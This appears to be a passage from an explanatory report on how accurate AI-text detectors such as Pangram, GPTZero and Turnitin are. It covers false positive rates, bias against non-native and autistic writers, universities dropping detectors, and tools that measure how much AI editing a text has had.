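Epoch AI's result of no errors in 495 passages is still reasonably compatible with a false positive rate of up to 0.6%, or about 1 in 165. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent human texts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for n = 495 falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n for any test without errors, so supporting a claim of 1 error in 10,000 takes about 30,000 human texts without a mistake.

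Even 0.6% is optimistic if errors cluster by author, because someone with an unusual style might trigger the detector every time. If we count authors instead of passages, zero errors among 99 people is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%.

The makers' tests are much larger. Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, give a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about 1 in 24,000. According to eesel AI, the company measured this on a million samples of English web text, which implies about 41 errors. In the closest independent check, Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. At the company's rate, about one would be expected, so the result is consistent with the claim but can't confirm it.

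| Test | Detector | Human texts | Wrongly flagged | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pangram 3.3.2 | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram, 2025 | 1,992 | 0 | 0.15% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram 3.3.2 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pangram 4 | 20,100 | 2 | 0.03% |
| Glickenhaus and colleagues (the maker) | Pangram 4 | 1,000,000 | about 41 | 0.005% |

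These tests all use human writing from before ChatGPT, though in the maker's case this is only probable, because nobody can be sure that later writing is human. Pangram trains on human writing from the same period, so some of the test texts may have been in its training data, which would make it look more accurate than it is. The tests also can't show how often a detector flags what people write in 2026, after years of reading chatbot prose.

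### Why detectors miss AI text

False negative rates vary much more than false positive rates. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, reduce 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018 to their key points and write them up again. Pangram 3.3.2 missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model that was the newest in the study. According to the study of books, the company reports a false negative rate of 0.14% for version 3.3. That figure comes from a different kind of text, and a buyer who relied on it would have had no warning of the miss rates on rewritten abstracts.

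To find out why, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors and set them to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models usually caught more than 85% of the text from its next model. The exceptions were GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors. The detectors caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's own output caught 97.4% of its rewrites.

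Detectors can be extended to new models, but this involves a trade-off between false positives and missed AI text. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each model, and counted an abstract as AI-written if any detector flagged it, they caught nearly all the AI text but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

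Pangram acknowledged in May 2026 that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human, and released an update. It has since replaced version 3.3.2, which Epoch AI and Nakajima and Mizuno tested, with Pangram 4. The company reports a false negative rate of 0.34% for the new version. Visokay and colleagues found that it missed 29% of the AI text in a benchmark of languages other than English, though most of that text came from models from about 2023.

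Detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), whose authors include Pangram's founders, compared an earlier version of Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles. The two agreed on 88.2%. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, Pangram labeled the article AI and GPTZero labeled it human. No one knows who wrote those articles, but since both detectors rarely flag human text, most were probably AI text that GPTZero missed. Some disagreement comes from definitions, since a detector can count lightly edited text as AI. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged most abstracts that a model had only lightly edited.

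### Is there a limit to what any detector can do?

In 2023 some researchers argued that detection would fail however good the software became. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. TV, the total variation distance between AI text and human text, is the largest gap any one test could achieve between the share of AI texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. TV is 0 if models write exactly as people do, and 1 if the two kinds of text never overlap.

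The limit follows from this definition. At any threshold, a detector's recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, and recall can't be more than 100%. The formula gives the area under the best curve that meets both conditions. If TV is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. To reach 0.9, TV must be at least 0.55. Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that as models get better at imitating people, TV will shrink and detection will get worse. Watermarking avoids this problem by deliberately making AI text different from human text.

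Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the relevant distance is between whole documents, and that it grows with length. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 60% of a model's sentences and 40% of a person's. For a single sentence, TV is 0.2 and the limit on AUROC is 0.68. If sentences are independent, 25 of them raise TV to 0.69 and the limit to 0.95, and 100 raise the limit to 0.999. Sentences in a real document aren't independent, so the limit rises more slowly, but small differences still add up.

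The theorem still holds, but the prediction people drew from it has not held up. Recall minus the false positive rate can never exceed TV, so a detector's results set a minimum for how far apart human and AI text must be. Three years and several generations of models later, Pangram caught all of Epoch AI's plain AI passages and flagged none of the human ones, so TV was close to 1 for those 500-word texts. Pangram's failures on Muse-Glimmer don't support the prediction either. Another detector caught 97.4% of Muse-Glimmer's text at a false positive rate of 1%, which implies a TV of at least 0.96. The text was easy to recognise, but Pangram hadn't yet been trained to do so.

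This is probably because companies train their models to write in a consistent, helpful style and don't try to reproduce the variety of human writing. That could change, and Epoch AI's imitation test shows that a few sample passages already make detection harder. The reply from Chakraborty and colleagues also offers little help with short texts. In tests by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of human-written restaurant reviews of fewer than 50 words as AI-generated. The reply assumes that all the sentences in a document come from one source, so it doesn't fit documents in which a person wrote only some of them.

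### How well people do without software

Most people can't reliably tell AI text from human text. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 covering text, images and voices. Only two of the 24 results for text were clearly better than guessing. In the studies of application statements and academic writing, which matter most to examiners and editors, people were right 58% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

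Ramos's method probably understates people's ability a little. It bases the uncertainty of each result on the number of judges, regardless of how many texts each one read, so a study with 17 judges would need about 74% accuracy to count as better than guessing. Even allowing for this, 58% is a poor basis for an accusation.

Isley and colleagues found somewhat better results among five admissions officers, who read such texts for a living. Each judged up to 100 essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Their AUROC was 0.70, which means they would rate an AI essay as more likely to be AI than a human one 70% of the time. One of the five gave nearly every essay the same rating.

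A few people do much better. In one study in Ramos's review, two raters who read applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Practice with the tools seems to help. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), cited by Jabarian and Imas, found that people who often use ChatGPT for their own writing accurately detect AI-written text. Jabarian and Imas doubt that institutions could rely on such people to screen the volume of text they need to.

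## Who is wrongly flagged, and what does a flag lead to?

A false positive rate is an average over many writers. A detector with a rate of 1% might wrongly flag each student once in a hundred essays, or it might wrongly flag a few students most of the time and the others never. Critics of detectors argue that the errors fall on a few people, mostly those writing in a second language.

### People writing in a second language

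In a small experiment, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-grade pupils. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

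Liang and colleagues attribute the wrong flags to predictable wording. Most of the seven detectors used GPT-2 to judge texts, and people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences, which a language model can predict more easily. To test this, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with word choices closer to a native speaker's, and the share flagged fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%.

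Emi (2025), in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, objects that Liang and colleagues still counted text as human after a model had modified it. That is a fair criticism of the rewriting test, but it doesn't affect the 61%, which comes from essays written without a model. A more serious weakness is that the two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language. One set came from exam candidates and the other from American schoolchildren, and the two groups had different tasks.

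Turnitin, whose detector was not among the seven, pointed out that all 91 TOEFL essays were shorter than 150 words, while its own product only scores texts of at least 300. It then tested its detector on texts by native speakers and by learners of English, taking from each group up to 2,000 texts of 150 to 300 words and up to 2,000 longer ones. Above 300 words, it found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Emi gives the rates as 1.3% and 1.4%. Between 150 and 300 words, the gap was larger and the error rate was well above the company's 1% target. The minimum length therefore provides much of the protection against wrongful flags, and a teacher who checks short answers with a detector that has no minimum loses it.

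Later tests of free detectors found smaller and less consistent gaps. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 free detectors on 41,743 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, about a quarter of whom were learning English. Most detectors gave English learners' essays higher AI scores, but the difference was usually small. Seven detectors misclassified essays by non-White learners significantly more often than other essays, and only one did so for White learners. However, there were about eight times as many non-White learners, which makes a difference of the same size easier to detect.

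Some of this bias came from detectors that hardly work. Six of the 16 did worse than guessing on a benchmark of similar essays. The errors of more accurate detectors tended to depend less on who had written the essay (correlation −0.49). The best detector, Desklib, gave learners and other pupils almost identical scores.

The mechanism that Liang and colleagues described may also matter less now. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) tested three families of detectors on Czech and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. The non-native writers' Czech was no more predictable than native speakers', and the newer detectors worked well without relying on predictability.

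### The same manuscript before and after editing

Comparisons between groups of writers are hard to interpret because the groups differ in what they write and why. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, notes that anyone can write in a formal register or follow a rigid template. If formal or templated writing looks machine-made, some of the apparent gap between groups may come from the kind of writing each group usually has to do.

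*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) got around this problem by comparing 135,389 documents by non-native writers with versions of the same documents revised by native-speaking editors at Wordvice, an editing company. The company forbade its editors to rewrite with AI. About 105,000 of the pairs date from 2018 to 2022, so practically any detector verdict of AI writing on them is a false positive. The table gives results for six of the 13 free detectors on these older documents.

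| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same human edits made Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ more likely to flag the text, and MAGE less likely. Honest writers therefore can't reliably lower their risk of a flag by improving their English, because the effect depends on which detector the reader uses. A second calculation in the paper puts MAGE's drop at 13 percentage points instead of 9, but it doesn't change the direction of the effect for any of the three detectors.

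The range from 0% to 100% is less alarming than it looks, because Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a cut-off of 0.5 for all of them, although the detectors measure different things. A detector that flags every human document has a badly placed cut-off, and a careful user would move it. But a teacher who downloads a free detector and treats any score above 0.5 as proof would make the same mistake. The study included no commercial detectors, and one of its three authors works for Wordvice.

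### Do the best commercial detectors still have this problem?

The gap in false positives for people writing in a second language has nearly disappeared. In admissions essays from before ChatGPT, Isley and colleagues found no evidence that false positives were more common among international applicants or people who had taken an English test. This is the most useful evidence available because neither GPTZero nor Pangram ran the study. The study could still have missed a modest difference because it had few false positives to compare. If about half of the 7,462 applications came from the three years before ChatGPT, GPTZero wrongly flagged only about 30 people and Pangram about 11.

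Pangram's own test is much larger. Emi reports that the company's detector flagged eight of 25,021 texts by learners of English (0.032%) and none of Liang and colleagues' 91 essays. Learners probably did face a slightly higher risk than the company's general rate of 0.01%, although Emi says the difference is not significant. At the general rate, one would expect two or three errors, and eight or more would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Still, the learners' rate of about 3 in 10,000 is far below the 61% from 2023.

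These low rates apply only to a verdict of "AI". When Isley and colleagues also counted "mixed" verdicts, Pangram wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 2.8% of the older essays, depending on the year, and between 6.3% and 11.9% of applicants had at least one wrongly flagged essay. A university that treats "mixed" as evidence of cheating will therefore wrongly suspect far more applicants than one that acts only on "AI" verdicts.

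### Autistic writers

Some autistic students and academics say that others have mistaken their writing for a chatbot's. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested the idea by running about 60,000 Reddit posts through the detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to identify text by GPT-2. The posts came from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with similar kinds of posts.

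The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Posts from the autism forums were shorter, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on posts cut to exactly 300 words. The detector then flagged 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference was statistically significant in both tests but amounted to about five extra flags per thousand posts.

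Chambers and Kelley could not check who was autistic. Some people who post in the autism forums are not autistic and some who post elsewhere are, which would tend to make a real difference look smaller. Some of the posts were written after 2020, so a few may really have been AI-generated. Predictable wording doesn't explain the result, since posts from the autism forums were, if anything, slightly less predictable. The biggest limit is the detector, which is seven years old and was designed for a model few people still use. The study is a reason to test current commercial detectors on autistic people's writing, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform.

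### Unequal suspicion

Teachers can accuse some groups of pupils more often than others even when the software is fair. Stowe and colleagues found that most detectors were less likely to misclassify essays by Black pupils. Yet in a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for an assignment, and the share was twice as high among Black teenagers as among white and Latino ones. The survey relies on the teenagers' own accounts, and their schools may not have used the detectors that Stowe and colleagues tested. Still, the contrast suggests some of the inequality comes from whom teachers choose to suspect. Emi makes a similar point about teachers who run a detector mainly on the work of non-native speakers.

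### How often is a flag right?

Even when a detector errs equally often on everyone, its positive predictive value depends on how much of the work is AI-written:

PPV = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a university checks 150,000 assignments in a term with a detector that catches 90% of AI-written work.

| AI-written share | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Positive predictive value |
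|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2,700 | 1,470 | 65% |
| 20% | 1% | 27,000 | 1,200 | 96% |
| 2% | 0.01% | 2,700 | 15 | over 99% |

If 2% of assignments are AI-written and the false positive rate is 1%, about one flag in three is wrong. If 20% are AI-written, 96% of flags are correct, but the number of honest assignments flagged falls only from 1,470 to 1,200. A high positive predictive value can therefore reassure a university while students still have to answer for more than a thousand assignments a term that they wrote themselves. Only a lower false positive rate reduces that number much.

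The true share of AI-written work is probably closer to 20% than to 2% in many places. At the programme that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero classified 29% of the essays submitted in 2025 as AI-written, even though applicants had signed a statement that they had not used AI. The share may differ for coursework. A student who has written in the same style under supervision is less likely than the class average to have used AI, so a flag on that student's essay is more likely to be wrong.

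### Why errors can fall on the same students

A student who writes 40 essays over a degree without any AI help, and faces a 1% risk of a false flag on each, has a 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. If the risk per essay is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 0.4%. Both figures assume that the errors are independent, so a false flag on one essay doesn't change the risk for the others.

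Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, explains that each student's writing style gives them their own false positive rate, which the average hides. The argument uses total variation distance to measure how much AI text differs from one student's own writing. If that distance is 0.05, any detector that catches 80% of AI text, however good the software, must also flag at least 75% of that student's honest essays. If one student in ten writes like this, the average false positive rate is at least 7.5%.

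Garland offers these numbers as an illustration, and the results for good detectors suggest that they are far too pessimistic. The same formula, worked backwards from a detector's error rates, gives an upper limit on the share of students who write that much like a machine. If a detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags only 0.1% of human text, the limit is about one student in 850. Garland's range for this share, 5% to 20%, rests partly on the results of Liang and colleagues, which came from much weaker detectors.

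The evidence on whether wrong flags cluster is mixed. If the seven detectors in Liang and colleagues' test had made their errors independently, all seven would have flagged about three of the 91 essays. They flagged 18. So a second detector of the same type adds less evidence than it seems to, since both may react to the same features. Isley and colleagues' data cover a different case, in which one detector reads several essays by the same person. In 2020, Pangram returned a verdict of "AI" or "mixed" on 1.4% of essays, and each applicant submitted five. If all the errors had fallen on the same applicants, 1.4% of applicants would have had at least one flag, and if the errors had been independent, about 6.8% would have. The actual figure was 6.3%, so the errors were nearly independent.

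However, five application essays on different topics may not be a good guide to a degree's worth of lab reports. Garland expects more overlap with AI text in constrained tasks, such as a 500-word summary of a set article, than in essays about the student's own experience. A student whose course consists mostly of constrained tasks would repeatedly face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged.

Clustering also affects how to interpret repeated flags. If 1,000 honest students each submit 40 essays to a detector with an average false positive rate of 1%, it will produce about 400 false flags. If the errors are independent, about 330 students will have at least one flag, and the chance that any particular student has five or more is about 1 in 20,000. A teacher who saw five flags on one student would reasonably conclude that the student was cheating. But if 20 of the students have a personal false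 positive rate of 50% and the rest have a rate of zero, those 20 will get about 20 false flags each, and the teacher would wrongly conclude that all of them were cheating. Running the detector on something the student wrote under supervision would help to distinguish cheating from a high personal false positive rate.

### What happens after a flag

An AI detector's flag is hard to contest because it doesn't identify a source text. Chambers and Kelley point out that a plagiarism checker can show the text a student copied, while an AI detector gives only a verdict and a score. At Washington State University, students could not see the Turnitin score until an instructor brought it up.

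Washington State University's figures are an unusual record of what happens to such cases. By the summer of 2023, the university had received about ten reports of suspected AI use, and students had appealed four of them, according to its *Summer 2023 AI Task Force Report* (2023). *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), a memo from the vice provost to instructors, covers 2023 to 2025. In 33% of the hearing board's cases about AI use in that period, the board found the student not responsible because the accuser's only evidence was a detector's result.

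The figure means that instructors brought a third of these cases on evidence that the university doesn't accept on its own, not that a third of the accused students were innocent. The memo doesn't give the number of cases. The figure also leaves out students, innocent or not, who accepted an accusation without a hearing.

Formal charges are only part of the harm. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied ran no detector and had no system for punishing AI use. Yet each essay that GPTZero classified as AI-written was associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower, after the researchers controlled for about 400 characteristics. In a separate exercise, admissions officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected of being AI-written, even after the researchers controlled for essay quality and GPTZero's classification.

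Officers' suspicions were often wrong. GPTZero classified as human about a third of the essays they leaned towards calling AI, in a sample where half the essays were AI-written. If fewer of the essays were AI-written, a larger share of their suspicions would be wrong. Applicants who lose marks because of a mistaken suspicion have no accusation to contest and will probably never know.

### Universities that switched detectors off

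In February 2026, Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector but kept the company's plagiarism checker. Davis gave three reasons: the detector produced false positives, the resulting accusations were causing students distress and anger, and students could not see their scores in advance. According to the memo, Turnitin analysed 148,547 pieces of work at the university in autumn 2024, so a 1% false positive rate would mean about 1,485 wrong flags.

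That estimate is a little too high, because it applies the false positive rate to every submission, including those that AI did write. If 20% were AI-written, it would be about 1,190. It also doesn't show how many flags became accusations. But Davis was right to worry about the scale. Turnitin advertises a false positive rate below 1% for documents in which it finds at least 20% AI writing, and outsiders have had trouble checking its claims. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that the company declined to make its detector available for testing. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the same number of submissions would produce about 15 wrong flags, so the scale of the problem depends heavily on which detector a university has bought.

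Vanderbilt University had made a similar calculation when it switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023. According to a blog post by the company Vappingo, Vanderbilt estimated that a 1% false positive rate on the 75,000 papers its students submitted in 2022 would have meant about 750 false accusations. *How Universities Buy Turnitin and AI Detection Tools*, published by the commercial website GradPilot, lists other universities that disabled the detector, including Yale, Johns Hopkins, Northwestern and New York University. Pittsburgh called it not yet reliable enough, and Iowa cited inconsistent outcomes. Davis's memo adds Berkeley, Indiana and Michigan State, bringing the total across the two lists to at least 16 universities besides Washington State.

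Not all of these universities rejected the detector because of its errors. Davis counts Colorado State among those that banned it, but the university's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* describes a decision to wait. The university objected that every essay would get a score whether or not the instructor wanted one, and that Turnitin was setting the timetable. A faculty group was to study the detector and recommend whether to adopt it.

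Teachers at Washington State objected to the cancellation of Turnitin's AI detector in a post on the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*. They complained that the change came mid-semester and without warning. They also said the university already prohibited accusations based only on the detector, so in its memo it was largely blaming the software for misuse that its own rules forbade. Some instructors had used a flag as a reason to look further, for example by comparing the essay with the student's earlier work. Without the detector, they would have to find suspicious essays themselves while the university was buying AI products and encouraging their use.

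The hearing board's figures weaken the teachers' second point, since some instructors clearly did rely on the detector alone. But the burden on teachers is real, and a detector can add to it or reduce it. Suppose each flag takes an hour to look into. In the example with 2% AI-written work, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% creates 4,170 hours of work, 1,470 of them spent on honest students. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the total is about 2,715 hours, nearly all spent on real cases. Without a detector, nobody spends those hours, but 2,700 AI-written assignments go unflagged unless a teacher notices them.

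Teachers will notice some students who use AI and wrongly suspect others, because most people are poor at recognising AI text. Banning detectors therefore removes one source of false accusations but not teachers' mistaken suspicions. Davis accepts this and notes that even people who use AI regularly can wrongly flag 4% or more of human texts. He says that suspicion is not enough to find a student responsible.

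If neither a detector nor a teacher's judgment is enough, the university needs other evidence, such as drafts, an oral defence or work done under supervision. Davis asks instructors to redesign their assessments to include secure elements of this kind. Faculty reply that some programmes can and others can't, especially online courses built around writing, where unauthorised AI use is hardest to rule out.

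## What happens to translation, language editing and assistive uses?

Some people whose work a detector flags used a model only to correct, translate or tidy up their own writing. The flag is correct, because a machine was involved, but the content is still theirs. This is a common way to use AI. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of writing requests asked the model to change the user's own text, for example by editing or translating it.

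### From spelling correction to full generation

| What the model does | Whose content it is | An origin-based rule | An accuracy-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | The person's | Penalizes it if any use of AI counts | Checks the person's claims |
| Polishes the style | The person's | Usually penalizes it | Also checks whether a claim has shifted |
| Turns dictation into tidy prose | The person's | Usually penalizes it | Also checks for misheard words |
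| Translates | The person's | Penalizes all of it, since the model chose every word | Also checks for mistranslation |
| Expands notes into an article | Partly the model's | Penalizes it | Also checks the claims the model added |
| Writes from a one-line request | The model's | Penalizes it | Checks every claim |

An accuracy-based rule applies the same test in every row, which is whether the claims are true. The lower rows need more checking because the model has had more chances to add or alter a claim. An origin-based rule needs a cut-off, and the amount of machine wording is a poor basis for setting it. A good translation replaces every word without adding any claims, while a model that expands someone's notes may keep most of their sentences and add two invented statistics.

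Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, distinguish a text's ideas (what its author decided to say) from its prose (the words used to say it). Either can come from a person or a model. When a model polishes or translates a person's writing, or cleans up their dictation, the result is human ideas in AI prose. When a person asks a chatbot for a plot or an argument and writes it up in their own words, the result is AI ideas in human prose.

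If the aim is to find out whose ideas a text contains, a detector that analyzes only wording misclassifies both human ideas in AI prose and AI ideas in human prose. In the study's main sample, Pangram 4.1 classified as human 96% of the texts that had AI ideas and human prose. A university that relied on it could penalize a student who used AI to translate their own essay and pass one who took the whole argument from a chatbot and wrote it up in their own words.

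### How detectors treat lightly edited text

In early tests for *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had language models polish human-written texts to varying degrees and ran the results through a range of detectors. GLTR, a free detector, flagged 7% of the untouched texts and 27% of those with 1% AI edits. After "extremely minor" edits by a small Meta model, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%.

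A study of Arabic shows that a model told to make tiny edits doesn't necessarily do so. Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, had ten models polish 400 Arabic articles published in 2020 or earlier, at settings of 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%. They manually ran 100 of the articles and their polished versions through Originality.ai, the most accurate detector they tried. It classified 92% of the untouched articles as human, but only 12% of those that Mistral or Gemma-3 had polished at the 10% setting.

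The study also measured how much each model actually changed, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Changing one word in a ten-word sentence leaves nine shared words out of eleven, a similarity of 82%. If a model replaces a fraction r of the words, the similarity is roughly (1 − r) / (1 + r), so each score gives an estimate of r. The middle column of the table shows this estimate for the 10% setting.

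| Model that polished the articles | Words replaced (estimate) | Classified as human by Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 74% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 18% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 23% |
| Mistral | 21% | 12% |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 24% | 76% |
| Gemma-3 | 38% | 12% |

So the drop to 12% came from models that replaced a fifth or more of the words. The one light edit, by Claude Sonnet 4, had almost no effect on how the writers' articles were classified. The amount of change doesn't explain everything, though, because LLaMA-3 replaced slightly more words than Mistral, yet the articles it edited mostly passed as human-written. Originality.ai probably detects some models' Arabic better than others', and Almohaimeed and colleagues give the same explanation.

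These numbers need checking before anyone relies on them. Originality.ai's results at the 10% and 25% settings are identical for all ten models, even though most of them changed noticeably more words at 25%. This is very unlikely to be chance and may be a recording error.

In 2026 tests on English text, the share of AI-edited writing that detectors flagged or labelled fully AI ranged from 0.01% to 80%. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged none of the unedited abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but 64% of them after a model had lightly edited them. GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited versions. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the rates were 80% for Pangram and 49% for GPTZero, though some of those authors had probably already used AI. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that commercial detectors classified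 only about 3% of polished peer reviews as fully AI-generated. eesel AI reports that in Pangram's own test on student writing edited with Grammarly, Apple Intelligence and Gemini, version 4 labelled 0.01% fully AI, down from 0.18% for the previous version.

Much of this gap comes from what each test counted. The two low figures count only verdicts of "fully AI", which are wrong for polished work. The study of abstracts counted every score of 0.5 or more, so its figure may include texts that the detector classified as partly AI. "Partly AI" is a correct description of an edited abstract, and the harm comes when an institution treats that verdict as proof of cheating.

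The choice of cut-off can decide whether an AI-assisted text is flagged. According to eesel AI, one of the scores that Pangram 4 gives software developers is the probability that a text is AI-generated plus half the probability that it is AI-assisted. A text with a 100% probability of being AI-assisted therefore scores 0.5. A university that flags scores of 0.5 or higher would flag it, but one with a cut-off of 0.6 would not.

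### Measuring how much a model changed

Detectors that only label text "human" or "AI" can't enforce a rule that allows some AI editing. Thai and colleagues, several of whom work for Pangram, built EditLens, a detector that instead estimates how much AI editing a text has had.

1. They collected human-written news, reviews, stories and educational articles from before the release of ChatGPT.
2. They had three commercial models edit these texts, drawing on a list of 303 instructions, such as "Fix any mistakes" and "Make it more descriptive".
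3. They measured how far each edited text had moved from its original. One of their measures, soft n-grams, counts the phrases in the edited text that closely match a phrase in the original. If 80 phrases out of 100 match, the change is 0.2.
4. They trained a language model to predict that number from the edited text alone.

The third step matters because a paraphrased paragraph has no boundary between human and machine sentences. Even if the model replaces every word with a synonym, the ideas in each sentence are still the writer's. So EditLens doesn't attribute individual words to the writer or the model.

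EditLens was right 90% of the time when sorting texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, compared with 75% for GPTZero and 73% for the version of Pangram available in 2025. Its scores also moved in the right direction, rising by 0.38 on average after one round of AI editing of a human text and falling by 0.33 on average when people edited AI text. One round of AI editing barely changed the score of a text that was already AI-generated.

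Thai and colleagues applied nine of Grammarly's standard commands to 197 human-written texts. EditLens scored "Fix any mistakes" as the smallest change, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" as the largest. A school that allowed correction but forbade rewriting would therefore have some chance of telling the two apart.

Texts with the same overall score can still differ in how a model was used. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word and splits the total into scope (how much of the text the model touched) and intensity (how heavily it edited those parts), which are multiplied together. If a model rewrote a fifth of an essay almost completely, with a scope of 0.2 and an intensity of 0.9, the total is 0.18. Small corrections throughout the essay, with a scope of 0.9 and an intensity of 0.2, give the same total. A teacher would probably object to the first use and accept the second. The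 combined scores agree closely with EditLens (rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.94) and hardly change when one person edits another's text.

Light editing is hard to measure because it leaves few traces. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) examined 14 statistical features of style and found that models shift them consistently when writing whole texts but not when editing. Edited texts do have telltale words, such as "notably", which was 27 times as common in them as in human writing, and "consequently", which was about 21 times as common.

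The amount of editing is also a questionable basis for a penalty. Someone who makes an error in every sentence needs more corrections than a fluent writer to reach the same result, so the score will tend to be highest for people with the weakest English or severe dyslexia. The score also measures changes in wording, which can be large even when the meaning stays the same. The soft n-grams measure can also miss changes in meaning, because it counts only phrases that remain in the text. If a model's only edit is to delete the sentence "we did not test this in children", the score is zero.

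### Judging the ideas separately

A more direct approach is to identify who came up with the content. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Actor*, built a detector that infers who created a text from its logical structure and who edited it from the style of its individual clauses. Desai and colleagues asked general-purpose models to judge ideas and prose separately. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised the ideas as human in 99.3% of the texts with human ideas and AI prose.

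Suppose 1,000 people submit their own work after a model has rewritten or polished it, and another 1,000 submit fully generated text. At the study's error rates, Fable 5.2 would flag about 812 of the first group and 965 of the second if it judged the prose, and about 7 and 892 if it judged the ideas. Judging the ideas avoids flagging nearly everyone who only wanted help with language, but it misses about three times as many generated texts (108 instead of 35).

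That is the strongest evidence so far that an exemption for language help could work, but it is limited. The 99.3% seems to come from about 150 texts, so a true error rate of 3% would also fit. The texts came from public collections, not from students or authors with something at stake. Someone who wants the exemption can try to make generated ideas look like their own. The other leading models were less reliable on the reverse case. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, recognised AI ideas in human prose only 72% of the time.

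### Who benefits from assistance

Most publishing scientists are not native English speakers, yet most of the indexed literature is in English. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how researchers' output changed after they started using AI for their manuscripts. They used 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from three archives, dated from 2018 to June 2024. They counted a researcher as an adopter from the first abstract that resembled AI-assisted writing, then compared that researcher's output before and after with that of similar non-adopters.

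| | arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) |
|---|---|---|
| All adopters | +36% | +60% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | +43% | +89% |
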